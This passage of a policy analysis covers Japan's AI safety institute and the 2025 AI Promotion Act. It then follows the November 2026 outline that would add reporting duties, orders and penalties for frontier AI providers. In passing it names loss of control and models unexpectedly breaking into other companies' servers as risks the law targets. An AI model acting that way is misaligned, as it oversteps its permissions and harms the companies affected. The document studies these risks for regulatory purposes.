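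The American institute got more from the same two companies. Under agreements signed in 2024, it was to receive their new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. NIST (2026) explained that developers now often give the institute versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can examine national security risks more thoroughly.

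J-AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. None of its three tasks includes a power to inspect, and its planned role in investigations under the AI Promotion Act is to provide technical support. Making the institute larger would not solve this problem by itself. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute, which is several times larger, would not get to test the two companies' new models.

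### Is a coordinating body enough?

Much of the evidence against J-AISI's design comes from J-AISI itself. It had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in January 2025 and still about 30 in March 2026, shortly after the government decided to enlarge it. J-AISI counted about 200 staff at the British institute and about 60 each at the American institute and the EU's AI Office. The March 2026 report gives no budget.

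J-AISI struggles to recruit because AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit what it can offer them. It relies partly on people seconded from private companies and planned in early 2025 to recruit more. Secondees bring skills that the state lacks, but they may return to firms that J-AISI's guidance affects. In both annual reports, J-AISI also complained that it is a "virtual organization" whose many members have different rules for handling information, and that layers of governance make it slow to respond. Its broad membership gives the security bodies a voice but contributes to these problems.

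The case for J-AISI is that it can help companies judge whether their AI products are safe, even though it has no power to punish them. Many Japanese companies build products on models that other firms developed, and must decide whether each product is safe enough for a hospital or a factory. J-AISI can bring ministries, researchers and companies together to help with those decisions. More than 30 organisations joined working groups that it set up in 2025 on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. Experts interviewed by J-AISI's task force said that evaluation results could become evidence that a company had taken reasonable care, which would give managers a reason to test.

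This argument is persuasive for companies that adopt AI, although J-AISI has published much more about its guides and meetings than about whether they have made products safer. The argument is weaker for frontier models. The GLM-5.3 study shows that a small team can learn something important about a dangerous capability, but the team did so more than a month after anyone could download the open-weight model, too late to prevent its release. For closed models, J-AISI depends on what developers choose to share.

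## Did later governments keep the safety agenda?

Kishida left office in October 2024 without settling whether Japan should have a law that could compel AI developers to cooperate with the state. In February 2024, a working group in his party, the LDP, had published a draft basic law for "responsible AI". Under it, the state would have designated the developers of large foundation models, required them to test their systems and report on their compliance, and punished those that disobeyed.

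Two months later the party published a new AI White Paper with a different emphasis. Its subtitle set the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. In May, government officials wrote *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on possible AI rules with a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI.

Kishida referred the question to a study group. When he opened it on 2 August 2024, he set out four principles for any new rules. They should combine risk reduction with innovation, be flexible enough for fast-changing technology, fit international guidelines, and cover the government's own purchase and use of AI. The principles allowed for penalties but did not require them.

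### A law without penalties

The study group finished its work under Shigeru Ishiba, prime minister from October 2024 to October 2025. Yutaka Matsuo, who also led the AI Strategy Council, chaired the group. His deputy was Akiko Murakami, the director of J-AISI, according to the minutes of the group's last meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Other members came from law firms, universities, the business federation Keidanren and a consumer advisers' association.

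The group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. It submitted its interim report on 4 February 2025. According to the official summary, *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), the members recommended a central body to direct AI policy, a national strategy, and government guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies would cooperate with the guidelines, and the state would investigate problems and give advice. For harms in particular industries, the group preferred to rely on those industries' existing laws. It thought new legal duties were justified only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. It also recommended that the government keep studying rules for future risks.

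Ishiba's government sent the AI Promotion Bill to parliament on 28 February 2025. Parliament passed it on 28 May, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of the Act's 28 articles concern the government. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all other ministers, and required the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), by One Asia Lawyers, points out that only Article 7 effectively places a duty on companies. They must cooperate with the government's AI measures, but the Act sets no punishment for refusing.

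The state's main power is in Article 16, which lets the government collect information on AI development and use, and analyse cases in which improper purposes or methods have harmed people's rights or interests. It can then offer companies "guidance, advice, information" and take "other necessary measures". Lawyers disagreed little about the first three, but the last phrase was vague. Clifford Chance's *Japan's inaugural AI regulations* (2025) noted press reports that it would let the government publish the names of offending companies. Being named could hurt a firm that sells to the Japanese public, but would matter much less to one with no reputation to protect in Japan.

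The government gave two reasons for the law, one for promoting AI and the other for regulating it. Its summary of the bill, *AI法案 概要* (2025), begins with evidence that Japan was behind in AI use and investment. Only 9% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China, and Japan ranked 12th for private AI investment in 2023. The second reason was public anxiety about AI. In Japan, 13% of respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation, a larger share than in the United States, Germany or China.

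A law without penalties was an odd response to the second set of figures. The government reasoned that existing laws already punished most harmful uses, and that guidelines and official advice would build trust without discouraging developers. The official overview of the Act presents it as a way to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. A supplementary clause requires the government to review how the Act is working and change it if necessary. Takaichi's government used that clause within about a year of the Act taking full effect.

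### Takaichi's first year

Sanae Takaichi, who had attended the AI Strategy Council's meetings in 2023 as science minister, became prime minister in October 2025. Her cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan that December. The government wanted half the public to use AI at first, and eventually 80%. The plan's draft outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, had four headings: faster adoption, stronger domestic development, leadership in AI governance, and continuing changes to society.

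Safety was treated as part of governance, and the most concrete promise was to double J-AISI's staff of about 30. TIMEWELL, a Japanese AI vendor, reports a longer-term target of 200 staff, roughly the size of the British institute. It also reports a plan for more than 100,000 civil servants to use generative AI from May 2026.

Spending followed the same priorities. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* lists more than 387.3 billion yen for a foundation model for robots and other physical AI and 1.1 billion yen for AI governance. Training a large model costs far more than evaluating one, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in commitment.

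The government also issued voluntary guidelines under the Act in December. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) explains that they cover overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan. The guidelines do not define "appropriate" AI or set mandatory standards. Each company chooses measures that suit its role and the purpose of its system.

Demands for penalties returned in April 2026, at first over harms that had little to do with frontier AI. An LDP panel asked the government to consider adding penalties to the Act because of deepfakes and copyright infringement, according to the Miami Herald's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy*. In May the party published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), whose subtitle calls for structural change towards an "AI-driven state". One chapter proposes replacing arguments over how strict regulation should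 be with the "design of trust".

On 14 July the cabinet adopted a revised Basic Plan that included a commitment to review the Act and related rules actively and constantly. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained in its comments on the draft that the government had allowed less than a week for responses, and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the December guidelines.

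Takaichi's government kept removing obstacles to AI while it considered new duties. In July parliament loosened restrictions on using personal data for AI development and strengthened safeguards against misuse (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026). On 26 October officials showed the government's AI strategy panel, an expert body set up under the Act, what public services and industry might look like in 2030. They noted that only 8.9% of the health and care sector had adopted generative AI (日本時事新聞, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示*, 2026). At the same meeting, they presented plans for a working group on amending the Act. On 5 December Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make room for AI.

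### Takaichi on loss of control

Takaichi described the dangers of frontier AI in unusually direct terms on 9 November 2026, when she joined a French-hosted meeting on AI security by video. She named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges and said countries had to work together because the effects cross borders, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also repeated that innovation and risk reduction had to go together and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon.

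Her digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, told reporters the next day that she had also promised to review the AI Promotion Act. He said Japan would use J-AISI's expertise to work more closely with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information.

It is less clear what Japan agreed to at the meeting. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi did not sign the closing document. Neither Jiji's account nor the report of Furukawa's press conference mentions a refusal. The claim rests on a single outlet until the Japanese or French government publishes a list of signatories.

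### The November 2026 outline

The working group on the Act first met on 28 October. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group, which also includes three other academics and lawyers specialising in digital law, a computer scientist, the head of the AI company ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told them that simply choosing between stricter and looser regulation could no longer deal with the problem.

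Some members doubted that Article 16 was enough. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), one said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. The members also asked whether the state could demand a report before harm had occurred, since the wording of Article 16 assumes that someone's rights have already been harmed.

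On 11 November officials gave the group a way to limit the new law. Only specified risks from AI above some level of capability would need hard law. Existing statutes and guidelines would cover everything else, including most of what users do with AI.

A fuller draft followed on 18 November, just three weeks after the first meeting. Its opening position was that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that the national policy of promoting AI need not change. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) lists the five things the amended law would contain:

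- a duty on covered providers to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm, together with a state power to demand reports
- a state power to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order
- a larger role for J-AISI

The strategy panel's outline of 27 November kept this approach. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (ITHome, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report, gives examples of the safety measures. Providers would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and stop them from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. These duties cover both misuse by people and actions a model takes on its own.

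The draft would cover a provider only if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use it to a certain extent. It explicitly includes foreign services that meet both tests. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Officials may exempt specialised services that are low-risk by design, and they are wary of placing the same duties on companies that merely build another firm's model into their products. Deepfakes and copyright, the subjects of the LDP panel's April request, still appear to be left to other laws and guidelines.

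Officials have not said what the capability threshold would be. They compared the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations with California's 10²⁶. Some working group members pointed out that developers will need less computing over time to reach the same capability, so a fixed computing threshold would increasingly miss dangerous models. Testing capabilities directly would avoid that problem but would require someone to run the tests, most obviously J-AISI.

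The reported penalties are uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also reports on-site inspections, penalties for false reports, and a plan to submit the bill in the 2027 parliamentary session. The draft of 18 November set no penalty amounts, and neither Jiji's nor Kyodo's report gives any. If the reported company fine is correct, it is smaller than California's maximum of $1 million and far below the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide sales or 15 million euros.

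### When a foreign provider refuses to answer

Suppose criminals shut down a hospital network using a chatbot that is run from abroad and has many users in Japan. The government asks the provider which safeguards failed and what it will change, but the provider does not reply.

| Stage | AI Promotion Act (2025) | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | The provider need not report it | The provider must report it |
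| The state asks questions | The provider has a duty to cooperate, without a penalty | The state can demand a report and punish a refusal |
| The state wants better safeguards | It can give guidance and advice | It can recommend changes, then order them |
| The provider still refuses | The state may be able to publish its name | The state can penalise it for defying the order |

Under the 2025 Act, the government could investigate with J-AISI's technical help, warn hospitals, and ask the police to pursue the criminals, but it could not make the provider explain anything. The November paper states that some companies had already declined to cooperate with investigations under Article 16, although it does not identify the companies or the investigations.

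Under the outline, the silence itself would be an offence if the chatbot met the tests for capability and use in Japan. The government would not have to prove that the provider had caused the attack. If it found the safeguards inadequate, it would first recommend changes and then order them.

Collecting the penalty could still be difficult. A company with no subsidiary or paying customers in Japan would have little to lose and might ignore a government order. Members of the working group warned that if the state could not enforce the law abroad, domestic companies would carry most of the burden. They also raised the case of open-weight models whose developers nobody can identify. If the hospital's attackers had downloaded such a model and run it themselves, there might be no provider to question.

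### Objections and replies

The drafters call their penalties "indirect" because the state would punish a company for defying it, not for careless development. A provider that neglected safety and contributed to a disaster could therefore avoid any penalty under this law by reporting the disaster promptly and obeying every order afterwards. Some working group members wanted to consider direct punishment and emergency orders where public safety was at stake.

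The draft's approach has a practical advantage because nobody can yet specify in a statute exactly which safeguards a frontier model needs, and an order tells a company what it must do before the state punishes it. Several members feared that firms would hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them. But orders work best when the state notices a problem early, and none of the five items in the draft is a licence or a compulsory test before release.

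Officials heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI are not public. Anthropic gave the strongest support for regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and backed binding rules on incident reports and six-monthly risk reports, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted governments to accept one another's evaluations, and proposed that a company's report under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards its legal duties in Japan.

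Google warned against a "rigid approach" and opposed duties that would apply before a model's release. It wanted incident reports only for cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether its models were open-weight. SB Intuitions asked the state to demand only necessary information and to protect trade secrets. Like some of the working group's members, it wanted the same rules for foreign and domestic services.

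The draft accommodates much of this. Officials promised to align the law with foreign rules, protect confidential information and avoid duplicate reports. They did not settle the dispute over when the safety duty should begin. The draft covers companies that provide AI services, but officials had earlier left open how the law should treat research, development and release. If the duty begins only when a service is on sale, the government will not learn about a dangerous model until the public can already use it.

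J-AISI's role in the new system is also unsettled. Faisal reports that the institute, now an adviser, would assess models' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, which would make it part of an enforcement system. The government aims to finalise the bill soon. An earlier Kyodo report, relayed by ITHome in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), gave the end of 2026 as the target for the complete reform plan.
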